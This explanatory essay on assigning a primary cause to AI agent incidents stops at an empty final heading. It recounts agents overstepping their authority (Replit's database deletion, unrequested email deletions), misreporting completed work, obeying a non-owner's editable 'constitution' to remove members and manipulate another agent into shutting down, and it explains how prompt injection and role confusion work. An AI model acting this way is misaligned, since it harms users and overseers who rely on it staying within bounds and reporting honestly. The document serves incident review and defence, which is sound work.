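# Choosing a primary cause when an AI agent's failures compound

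## How can one agent incident have three causes at once?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as a command line, a mailbox or a web browser, and reacts to the results. Unlike a chatbot, it can delete files or send money without a person acting on its output. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 incidents with such agents, all first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In another, a personal assistant deleted more than 200 emails although its user had asked only for suggestions. Wang and colleagues count an event as an agent incident if the agent took an action through a tool and the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*,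 use a wider definition that also includes harm caused indirectly by the use of an agent.

Incident review is the work of explaining an incident, which somebody usually has to do afterwards. Its core is what *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes as single-incident causal analysis, in which the analyst reconstructs what happened in one event and why, looking for technical, organisational and contextual factors. A contributing factor is any event or condition that made the harm happen, or made it more likely or worse, and a reviewer can list as many of these as the evidence supports. Often the reviewer must also name a primary cause, the one that the review places above the others. Choosing it is difficult because the answer depends on the rule that the reviewer applies.

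Contributing factors act at different times. A trigger is the event that set off the harm, and an enabling condition is a standing circumstance that allowed it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody may change the code. The agent's commands were the trigger. According to the report that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent's development work shared a database with the live site, which was an enabling condition. Ezell and colleagues similarly distinguish factors that predispose an agent to fail, such as its training or standing instructions, from factors that precipitate a particular failure, such as something the agent read that day. They place the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding and acting in a third group, closest to the harm.

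It also matters who was speaking to the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's owner as the person who configures it and may command it, and a non-owner as anyone else who interacts with it. The paper also distinguishes displayed identity from verified authority, since a name in a chat window does not establish that the person behind it may give orders.

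### Three mechanisms

Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of recruitment software that uses a language model to score whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model does. The candidate could do this without access to the software, because the software itself fetched the text and passed it to the model.

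An agent has poor self-knowledge when its picture of its own state, rules, abilities, limits or past actions is wrong or missing. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent, Ash, to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its local mail set-up instead, then reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Another time, when asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping point and announced that the set-up was complete.

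Authority confusion is an agent's failure to tell who may give it orders or what it has permission to do. The first failure occurred when a non-owner asked the agent Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash returned a file with 124 records, most of them unrelated to the person asking, and on a further request handed over the contents of nine unrelated messages. The second can happen even when the user is entitled to give orders. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list, but it also archives some threads and deletes a few messages. Nothing important is lost, but the agent has done more than she allowed.

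Shapira and colleagues trace failures of the last two kinds to the agents' lack of a stakeholder model and a self-model. A stakeholder model is a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom it merely talks to, who else its actions might affect, and what it owes to each. The agents had a designated owner, but apart from their written instructions and the conversation itself, they had no reliable way to tell the owner from anyone else. They tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most coercively. A self-model would let an agent recognise that a task exceeds its competence and hand it back. On Mirsky's scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5, the agents took actions suited to level 4 (installing software, changing their own configuration) with the understanding of level 2, where a system can execute well-defined sub-tasks but cannot tell when to defer to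 a human. Shapira and colleagues also found that the agents lacked a private space for deliberation. For instance, Ash said it would reply only by email while it was posting about the same matter in a public channel.

### The constitution incident

All three mechanisms appear together in the tenth case study of *Agents of Chaos*. Shapira and colleagues published the first version of their findings on 23 February 2026, the same month as the live laboratory deployment they studied. Six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account and a place on Discord, a chat platform. One agent, Ash, used the model Kimi K2.5. Its operating instructions and long-term memory were ordinary text files that it could rewrite.

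The steps below follow the written case study and the dates on its logs.

1. Before 11 February, the research team sets Ash up with unrestricted access to its machine's command line and puts it on a Discord server that non-owners also use. *Enabling conditions.*
2. On 11 February a non-owner, Negev, proposes that the two of them write a "constitution", a set of rules for how Ash manages the Discord channel. Ash takes part. *Authority confusion enters.*
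3. Ash saves a link to the document in its memory file. The document itself sits on GitHub Gist, a text-sharing site, where Negev can go on editing it. *Poor self-knowledge enters.*
4. Negev edits the document. The additions include "holidays", on which Ash is to behave in prescribed ways, and a table of banned members with alleged reasons for each ban. *Prompt injection enters.*
5. Negev reminds Ash to consult the document and act on it. Ash refuses roughly half the time.
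6. After refusals Negev revises the document and tries again. In the end Ash complies in every case.
7. Ash removes members from the server, researchers among them. It also sends another agent, Flux, manipulative emails meant to make Flux shut down.
8. Other agents ask about the constitution. Ash gives the link to the agent Jarvis and explains what the document means, though nobody had instructed it to pass the link on.

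The case study gives no order for the events in steps 7 and 8, so the numbers there are only for reference. Its opening summary reports that Ash complied about half the time, but the fuller account ends with Ash complying in all cases. The two statements are consistent if Ash complied about half the time at first and in all cases after Negev's revisions.

Where each mechanism enters is partly a matter of judgement. Authority confusion has the clearest starting point. In step 2, Negev did not hide who was speaking and had no administrative control over Ash. The rules for how Ash runs a channel and removes people from it are for its owner to set, or at least approve. The confusion could also start at step 7, if drafting a document with a stranger does no harm until the agent enforces it without asking anybody. Both readings fit the definition, but they put the start of the confusion at opposite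 ends of the timeline.

Poor self-knowledge is more of an inference. From step 3 onwards, Ash's memory linked to a set of rules that somebody else could change, and Ash kept using the link as if the rules were settled. Shapira and colleagues interpret this as Ash being insufficiently able to reason about its own rules and detect that a non-owner was updating them. They base this diagnosis on behaviour, and say that when they write of an agent "believing" or "refusing", they mean what it observably did and reported, not its inner workings. An agent that noticed the edits and carried on anyway would have left much the same record.

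The injection is the easiest cause to locate because it consists of specific lines that Negev added in step 4 and that took effect once Ash read them. They reached Ash differently from the hidden sentence in the CV, through a document that Ash had already accepted as a source of rules. Ash had helped write that document and had itself stored the link, and Negev openly asked Ash to read the page.

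The "half" in step 5 does not measure how often agents in general would refuse. It comes from one agent and one determined person, and the study did not document all of its unsuccessful attempts. Shapira and colleagues call their system "homebrewed" and say they did not set out to estimate failure rates. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks and were encouraged to probe the agents and try to break them. The agents had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and no limits on their use of tools. The set-up did not follow OpenClaw's own security advice that these agents are not meant to interact with several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord.

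In other cases from the same study, agents resisted manipulation. One agent refused instructions disguised in encoded text, images and fake configuration commands, and kept refusing through more than 14 variations of an attempt to claim system privileges. The constitution incident shows that the whole sequence can happen in a deployment with real email, memory and chat, which is enough for a discussion of causes. The researchers also recorded each stage of the incident, which rarely happens with failures at companies.

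### How causes combine

Three causes in one incident can be related in different ways, and a list of contributing factors doesn't show how. Four patterns cover most of the cases reviewers see.

| Pattern | Relation between the causes | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | One cause brings about the next | An agent lacks a tool for deleting one email, so it wipes its mail set-up and can no longer use its mail at all |
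| Joint necessity | The harm needs all of the causes together | An agent leaks private files because it reads a hostile email and also has access to the files |
| Each sufficient alone | Any one of the causes would have produced the harm | A planted instruction orders an agent to wipe a database that the agent's own next command would have wiped anyway |
| Shared deeper cause | One underlying fault produces several visible failures | Two agents confirm each other's check of a sender, and both checks rely on the same chat account |

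The most familiar pattern is the chain, in which design choices and circumstances lead to an error by the agent, and the error leads to the harm. Ezell and colleagues base their whole framework on this pattern. The order of events doesn't establish whether the origin or the last step before the damage is the primary cause, though it inclines reviewers to choose one of them.

Joint necessity is harder to spot, because every ingredient can look harmless when somebody inspects it separately. Ezell and colleagues cite a case from April 2025, in which OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o and the model became excessively flattering. The company had made several changes to better incorporate user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, and OpenAI's hypothesis was that they may have done the damage in combination. If that is right, the question of which change caused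 the flattery has no good answer. (The case concerns a chat model and not an agent's use of tools, but the logic carries over.)

The database example in the third row is invented. Its two possible causes are the planted instruction and the agent's own mistake. Removing just one of them would not have saved the database, so the usual test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the suspected cause, counts neither as a cause. The literature on counterfactual theories of causation covers this problem at length.

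*Agents of Chaos* documents an example of a shared deeper cause. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and alleging that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the message, and each took the other's verdict as support. But both relied on the owner's Discord account to decide whom to trust, and that was one of the accounts the researcher claimed had been stolen. If the story had been true, both agents would have been wrong for the same reason, and a reviewer who recorded two independent errors would have counted one fault twice.

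The constitution incident does not fit neatly into any single row. Steps 2, 3 and 5 form a chain, since without the agreement to write rules there would have been no link to store and nothing to consult. Two conditions within that chain were jointly necessary, because the link in Ash's memory mattered only while Negev could still edit the page behind it. If Ash had saved a fixed copy of the text, the later edits would not have reached Ash by that route. But Negev might have sent the new version by chat, in which case the memory file was convenient but not necessary.

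One cause may even have been enough by itself. Agents in the same study carried out most requests that non-owners made directly, as long as nothing looked openly harmful, so Ash might have removed the members in response to a plain request, without the constitution. The case study does not include that comparison, so a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the planted text was necessary or only the method Negev chose.

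### Three causes, or one under three names?

Judging by the last row of the table, prompt injection and authority confusion may be two descriptions of the same fault. If they are, the constitution incident had fewer causes than its timeline suggests.

A language model receives everything as a sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and produces. The owner's orders, a stranger's message and the contents of a web page all reach the model as the same kind of token, which Shapira and colleagues argue makes instructions and data "fundamentally indistinguishable". They conclude that prompt injection is a structural feature of such systems, not a bug that a patch could remove. They make this argument to help explain why agents lack a stakeholder model. On this account, an agent that obeys a planted sentence and an agent that obeys a stranger fail for the same reason, which is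 that nothing in the input reliably establishes who is entitled to give orders.

David C reaches nearly the same conclusion from computer security. Database software keeps commands and stored data apart, so engineers could largely eliminate SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles commands into a database through a form field. A language model has no such separation; it only predicts the next token. David C therefore proposes regarding the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as smuggled code. In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to act on their behalf, which is close to a definition of authority confusion.

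The claim also has experimental support. Developers mark each piece of a model's input with a role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and train the model to obey some roles and not others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these marks. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigned to a piece of text. The training used identical text under every mark, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the mark. When text that sounded like a user was marked as tool output, the classifiers still classified it as user text with a probability of 76% to 88% across four models. Measured role confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to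 70% where it was highest.

Ye and colleagues also found that the models could mistake outside text for their own reasoning, if it was written in the right style, and then act on it with little scrutiny. An agent that does this is wrong about what it has concluded, which is a form of poor self-knowledge. So all three mechanisms (injection, authority and self-knowledge) might, at least in some incidents, come from a single inability to keep track of where text came from. However, Ye and colleagues applied their classifiers to four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, which did not include Kimi K2.5, the model behind Ash. Nobody has measured whether Ash lost track of the source of the constitution in this way.

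Other evidence shows that agents overstep their authority even without planted text. Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, a test of 286 tasks that an agent can finish within its permissions but that also give it a chance to exceed them. The agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of runs overall. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, one version contained a malicious injection and the other an ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% with the ordinary pressure.

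Authority confusion did not fade when the prompt injection was gone, which suggests that the two are distinct. When Wang and colleagues replicated reported incidents, one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caused no harm where the reported cause was an untrusted instruction, but caused harm in 29% of sessions where it was "unchecked authority". They use that term for high-impact actions that would require a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope in a human process.

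These figures do not refute the one-defect view outright. Developers train models against known injection attacks, and Ye and colleagues argue that current defences consist largely of memorised attack patterns. If so, a model could resist familiar injections and still confuse sources. The replications that Wang and colleagues grouped under the two causes were also different incidents rather than matched pairs. But the figures do establish that the overlap is partial. Injection involves a mistake about who may give orders, because a planted instruction succeeds only if the agent grants it authority that its source lacks. How far a legitimate order extends is a separate question. The user who asked for suggestions about her mailbox was entitled to ask, and better tracking of sources would not have kept the agent from deleting her messages. Poor self-knowledge is similarly separate, since the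 background scripts with no stopping point did not depend on a mistake about anyone's identity.

AuthorizationBench also divides injections into two types, which helps with labelling. One type directly commands an action. The other uses a forged policy, approval or similar document to change what the agent thinks it is allowed to do. Negev's constitution had features of both. Its holidays were instructions to Ash, while the document as a whole, with its table of bans, was presented as the rules under which Ash was allowed to remove people. The constitution had no authority, but "forged" is not quite the right word for it, because Ash had helped write it and it did not imitate a genuine original.

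The two views lead to different entries on an incident form. If injection and authority confusion are one defect, a reviewer should record it once, for instance as "acted on text without regard to its source", and note that the text came in through the edited document. There would be nothing to rank, and listing both would make the incident look more complicated than it was. A single remedy would also cover both. David C passes on a proposal that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under that rule, while Ash was reading Negev's page, it could have done only what Negev was entitled to do.

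If prompt injection and overstepping are separate causes, both belong on the form, and there is a real choice about which is primary. Their remedies also differ. Wang and colleagues point out that defences against prompt injection look for injected instructions, so they cannot detect incidents that contain none. Asking the user looks more promising for overstepping. In the AuthorizationBench runs, agents that asked the user before completing a task exceeded their permissions in 14.0% of cases, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Zhang and colleagues caution that this is an association, and that studies with real users would be needed to show whether asking reduces overstepping.

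Existing labelling schemes in effect prioritize some causes over others. Wang and colleagues treat "untrusted instruction", "unchecked authority" and "manipulation" (a person or agent persuades the agent in conversation) as different root causes. They assign one to each incident, and where a report names several, they choose the one closest to the agent's decision. The constitution incident contains some evidence for all three: manipulation in step 2, an untrusted instruction in steps 4 and 5, and unchecked authority in step 7, where Ash removed people without anyone confirming the decision.

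Ezell and colleagues allow one incident to be listed under several factors and warn that their categories overlap. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that attackers could use to extract confidential data with a malicious email. They classify the missing filter as a system factor, the email as a contextual factor, and the model's response to the email as a cognitive error. When it is unclear where a factor belongs, they advise choosing the category that best helps to identify a fix.

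For the constitution incident, the case for two labels is stronger than it would be for a hidden sentence on a web page. In step 2, a non-owner openly made a proposal, with no planted text, so the agent's mistake was about entitlement. Step 4 added text whose effect depended on that earlier mistake. A reviewer can record both labels without counting anything twice if each label names the step it applies to. In other incidents, the record may not show which label applies. From the public information on EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Only the first would be a confusion about the source. To decide between them, an investigator would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning traces.

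## Why name one primary cause at all?

Different people want a primary cause for different purposes. A company that runs an agent wants to know what to change before restarting it. People who keep incident databases want one code per event so that the category counts add up to the total. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave each of their incidents a single root cause. Courts and insurers have to decide who pays. The public wants an explanation short enough to remember. These purposes can call for different answers about the same event, as they did after a road death in 2018.

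### One crash, four answers

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system still in development, and one operator sat behind the wheel to step in when the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report is a thorough official investigation of an automated system that made errors under human supervision, although the car did not run on a language model.

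The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, braking within its design limits could no longer prevent one. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the operator to brake in that situation. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact.

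The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate means of dealing with automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It listed the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing as further factors. The report's findings include the software's failure to recognise the pedestrian, but the statement of probable cause mentions the system only as something the operator should have monitored.

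Those findings also help explain why the operator was not watching. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars, and it rarely checked afterwards whether operators had followed its rules, though it was able to. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote in a concurring statement that the operator had made the same trip 73 times without a crash, and that she glanced at her phone 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that Uber's safety culture had contributed to her distraction, which means that a contributing factor had helped bring about the probable cause.

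The NTSB's six recommendations all concerned the management or regulation of testing instead. It addressed two to the federal road safety regulator, two to the state of Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle agencies and one to Uber.

| Purpose | Candidate for the primary cause in Tempe | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a fix | Uber's management of safety risk | Better supervision would also protect against the next distracted operator |
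| Compiling statistics | Operator distraction | The category allows comparison with other road crashes |
| Settling liability | No answer without a legal standard | The operator and Uber had different duties |
| Informing the public | Reliance on one person to catch the system's errors | It explains both the software's part and the operator's |

The statistical answer has a drawback, because a database that kept only the first cause would record the crash as another case of driver error. According to Landsberg's statement, such errors are behind more than 90% of crashes. Anyone using the database to study automated driving would not find the software's failure in it.

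It is harder to establish whether the NTSB's ranking steered blame towards the operator. In March 2019, eight months before the report, a county prosecutor in Arizona announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors in another county charged the operator in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The ranking matched that outcome, and readers could easily have taken it as official support, but it could not have influenced the earlier decision about Uber. Press coverage did not always follow the ranking either. WNYC's headline, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, put the software first.

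### What accident investigators have to name

Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the NTSB to establish the "facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates. Other federal agencies may take part in an investigation but not in the decision about probable cause. Galison, a historian of science, dates the duty to the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which gave it to a predecessor of the NTSB. The law is also meant to keep the finding separate from questions of blame. NTSB investigations do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and litigants may not use any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

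Most other countries' air accident investigators work under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The sole objective of an Annex 13 investigation is prevention, and any proceedings to apportion blame must be separate (ICAO, 2015). The annex defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and contributing factors as those that, if absent, would have made it less likely or less severe. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a summary of the current rule by the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), a final report gives "causes and/or contributing factors", both immediate and systemic. A state can therefore comply by listing only contributing factors, and the rule does not require it to name a single cause.

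The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) makes use of that freedom. It begins with safety factors, which are events or conditions that increase risk. Under the definition in the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, a safety factor is a contributing factor if, without it, one of three things would probably have been true:

- the accident would not have happened;
- the harm would not have happened or would have been less serious;
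- another contributing factor would not have occurred or existed.

Investigators test whether the factor probably existed and probably had an influence, where "probably" means a likelihood of 66% or more. This is stricter than the balance of probabilities in civil courts (more than 50%) but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The third condition lets investigators judge one link at a time. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) contrasts this with judging every factor by its relation to the accident. Suppose a shift roster led to a ship's grounding through three links, and an investigator considers each link 70% likely. If the links are independent, the chance that all three held is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The roster passes the ATSB's test because each link exceeds 66%, but it would fail a civil court's test if this were the only route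 from roster to grounding. The method therefore lets investigators include remote, organisational factors that a direct test would exclude.

After a Fairchild Metro 23 crashed in Queensland in 2005, lawyers for Australia's aviation regulator argued at the inquest that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau overemphasised organisational influences. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that the coroner disagreed, but questioned the 66% threshold for judgements about human behaviour and thought that issues of high and low relevance should not need the same level of proof.

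The definition also excludes some events that were necessary for the accident. In the ATSB's example, a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, so the train leaves late and later hits a bus at a level crossing. The train would have missed the bus if it had left on time, but the late start did not make the journey more dangerous, so it was not a safety factor and cannot be a contributing safety factor. Similarly, a reviewer of an agent incident could leave out that somebody happened to start the agent on a Tuesday.

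The Australian Transport Safety Bureau does not rank contributing factors, because ranking would require more judgements from investigators and some parties would read the order as a scale of blame. Instead, it ranks problems by their risk to future operations, and a problem can rank highly without having contributed to the accident. When a Boeing 747 overran a runway in Bangkok in 1999, investigators concluded that the lack of grooves in the runway had not contributed, but they still recorded it as a safety issue.

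### The case against "probable cause"

C. O. Miller, a former director of the NTSB's Bureau of Aviation Safety, was a prominent early critic of the phrase. In Australia, a tribunal criticised the ATSB's predecessor in 1983 for listing only one cause of an accident, a pilot's action, when other factors had also played a causal role. The agency changed its wording to "significant factors", but generally required near certainty before it listed one. According to the ATSB, the lists still consisted mostly of technical problems and pilots' actions, and rarely included organisational problems. This suggests that replacing the word "cause" achieves little if the standard of proof still favours the last events before the accident.

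The NTSB's reports may have the same tendency. The ATSB cites a 2007 analysis of US commercial aviation accidents in which only a small proportion of the recorded factors concerned organisations or their safeguards. The ATSB attributes this to the NTSB's method, which relates each factor directly to the accident. The finding is consistent with that explanation, but organisational factors may instead have been less common or harder to find evidence for.

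Another objection is that a finding of probable cause affects liability even though the law is meant to prevent this. Lawyers cannot put the report before a jury, but they can still use it to work out whom to sue and for what. People on all sides of aviation lawsuits had described the NTSB's findings as a "roadmap to liability", and *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), recommended a more expansive statement of causation.

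IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) that the paragraph headed "causes" is often the only part of a long report that the media read, so an accident with many origins appears to the public to result from a few easily avoided errors. It wants "contributing factors" to replace "causes" throughout, and lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay among the countries whose investigators avoid the word. IFALPA has an interest in the change because it represents pilots, whom these paragraphs name most often, and it offers no measurements of how readers respond to the two terms.

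The argument for a single statement is that it forces investigators to set priorities. It commits them to a view that others can challenge, whereas a list of fifteen contributing factors lets each party choose the one that suits it. The ATSB's experience gives this argument some support. The agency often meets organisations that see no need to fix a problem unless an investigation shows that it contributed to an accident, so a causal finding can persuade them when a general warning does not.

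But setting priorities for action doesn't require ranking causes. The ATSB sets its priorities by future risk. In Tempe, the NTSB ranked the operator first but directed its recommendations elsewhere, so anyone who used the probable cause to decide what to fix first would have chosen the wrong thing.

The NTSB has since shown that the law allows a broader statement. In January 2026 it reported on the previous year's midair collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* describes a lengthy probable cause that included the aviation regulator's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway, the overloaded control tower's loss of situational awareness, and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about errors in their altitude instruments.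 Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, said at the time that human error in a complex system "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". She was on the Board in 2019 when it named the Tempe operator's inattention as the probable cause.

However, a statement as broad as the one on Washington does little to rank the causes. Reviewers who want the discipline of a single answer risk misleading some readers, but they can reduce that risk by stating what the answer is for.

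### Cause is not fault

Much of the trouble with "probable cause" arises because readers take it to mean "whose fault it was". The first case study in *Agents of Chaos* shows why the two can differ. In it, the agent Ash wiped its own email set-up to delete a fictional password that a non-owner, Natalie, had asked it to keep secret. When she pressed Ash to delete the email, it presented resetting the account as the "nuclear" option. She approved it, Ash checked again, and she approved it a second time. Ash's owner, Chris, later had to reinstall the mail server by hand.

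Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and list five candidates: the non-owner for asking, the agent for complying, the owner for not controlling access, the framework's developers for allowing free use of the command line, and the model's provider for training that left the agent open to this kind of pressure. They leave the question open, noting that psychology, philosophy and law would each approach it differently.

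Any of the five could be a cause if the mail set-up would have survived had that party acted differently. To be at fault, the party must also have failed to meet a standard that applied to it. Ash's commands were the act closest to the damage, but Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" only for people and institutions, so in their terms Ash can be a cause without being at fault.

Natalie's case most clearly separates cause from fault. She asked for the deletion and twice approved the reset, but the study had invited its participants to try to break the agents. A stranger who did the same to a company's agent might well be at fault, because a different standard of conduct would apply, even though the causal account would be the same.

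The framework developers may not belong on the list. According to the study, the research team gave the agents unrestricted command-line access, contrary to the framework's default settings. If so, that cause lies with the people who configured the agents. A reviewer should therefore establish who did what before considering fault. Another AI agent apparently assigned fault first when it put Ash on an "arrests" list for credential theft, although Natalie had chosen to share the password.

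The ATSB keeps blame out of the analysis by asking whether it would be desirable for the event or condition to be different in a similar situation. In Ash's case, the answer is yes for the reset, the missing access controls and the lack of a tool for deleting a single email, even if nobody involved did anything wrong.

### What AI rules ask for

Three sets of AI rules on incident reporting stop short of the NTSB's requirement. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. A provider must report a serious incident to the national authority once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but shorter for deaths and serious disruption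 of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

Article 73 applies to serious incidents in which the system was involved, even if it was not the main cause. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", so a provider could not avoid reporting by arguing that a user's mistake mattered more. Many agents in this field would fall outside the article, since an assistant that only sorts a mailbox, for example, is not normally a high-risk system.

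The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to calling for a primary cause. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most capable models. Signatories agree to include a "root cause analysis" in their reports on serious incidents. Although "cause" is singular, the analysis should describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. For the constitution incident, it would cover both the non-owner's edits and the missing control over who could make them, without having to rank them.

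California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires less. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days of discovery. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it does not have to name a cause.

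None of the three requires a single cause, so a reviewer who has to name one for an agent incident is usually following a company's form or a researcher's coding scheme. But when an AI system drives a vehicle on US roads and the NTSB decides to investigate, the agency determines a probable cause. It is doing so now for a collision in Santa Monica between a driverless Waymo car and a student, who reported minor injuries (NTSB, 2026).

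## Is the primary cause the earliest point someone could control?

A reviewer who must name one cause can work through the events in order and stop at the first moment when somebody could have prevented the harm. That moment is the earliest controllable point. Finding it takes four steps:

1. List the events and decisions in order of time.
2. At each one, identify a party who could have acted differently, and check whether that party had the knowledge, the authority and the means to do so at the time.
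3. Decide whether acting would have prevented the harm.
4. Choose the first event that passes both checks.

For example, when Replit's coding agent deleted SaaStr's live database, the first cause on the list came well before the agent's commands: development work shared a database with the live site. Replit supplied the agent and could have provided a separate development database, in which case the same commands would have deleted no live data. If Replit could also have foreseen the danger, the shared database is the primary cause, even though the commands did the damage.

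Step 3 is a but-for test, so it has trouble with causes that were each sufficient alone. Under Step 2, which distinguishes the rule, a condition that nobody could have changed cannot be the primary cause, however much it contributed.

### Where the rule comes from

The emphasis on control comes from industrial safety. Managers at the Savannah River Plant, a US nuclear site in South Carolina, worried that reports on reactor incidents lacked the detail needed to prevent a repeat. *Root Cause Analysis at the Savannah River Plant* (Paradies and Busch, 1988) defined a root cause as the most basic cause that an investigator can reasonably identify and that "management has control to fix". The investigator keeps asking "why?" until a fix seems obvious.

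In their example, an operator prepares a reactor system for a test and leaves a valve open. The operator was well trained, the valve was correctly labeled, and the written procedure included closing it. But the procedure packed several actions into each paragraph, which makes single steps easy to miss. An investigator who stopped at "operator error" would not have found the fix, which is to rewrite the procedure with one action per step and a box to tick.

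Paradies and Busch allowed for more than one cause per event. The average event at the plant had 2.5 causes, and a few had ten or more. The most basic cause is the one at the end of a chain of "whys", and it is not always the earliest, because the chain can lead to a standing condition with no clear date. A reviewer who wants exactly one cause therefore has to add "earliest" as a tie-break.

In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explains that every cause has causes of its own, so investigators need a pragmatic "stop-rule" to end their search for the cause of an accident. He wrote in a 1990 article, *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents*, that investigators usually stop when information runs out, when they reach a familiar explanation, or when they find something they know how to fix. Where they stop depends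 on their job, so a designer and a judge may stop at different places in the same chain of causes.

Rasmussen was describing what investigators do, not recommending it. A familiar explanation is a particularly poor reason to stop looking for causes. *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, the opening chapter of Erik Hollnagel's book *The ETTO Principle*, cites Nietzsche's remark that people settle for the first interpretation that makes the unknown familiar, and applies it to accident investigators. Rasmussen also observed that investigations typically conclude that the "root cause" was an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot or a train driver. Under the earliest-controllable-point rule, the reviewer starts from the beginning of the timeline instead. The rule keeps only one of Rasmussen's stopping points, the available cure, and makes that habit a requirement.

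The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood gave the idea a more general form in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). He argued that in practical matters, the cause of an event is the condition we can produce or prevent. He imagined a car that skids on a bend and overturns. For the driver, the cause is taking the bend too fast; for the county surveyor, it is the road surface; and for the manufacturer, it is the car's design. Each names the condition he can change. In this sense of the word, someone who could change none of the conditions would have no cause to name.

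If Collingwood is right, a reviewer must decide whose control matters before they can identify a single earliest controllable point. The driver, the surveyor and the manufacturer agree about the facts, so further investigation would not bring them to one answer.

### Rules that choose a different point

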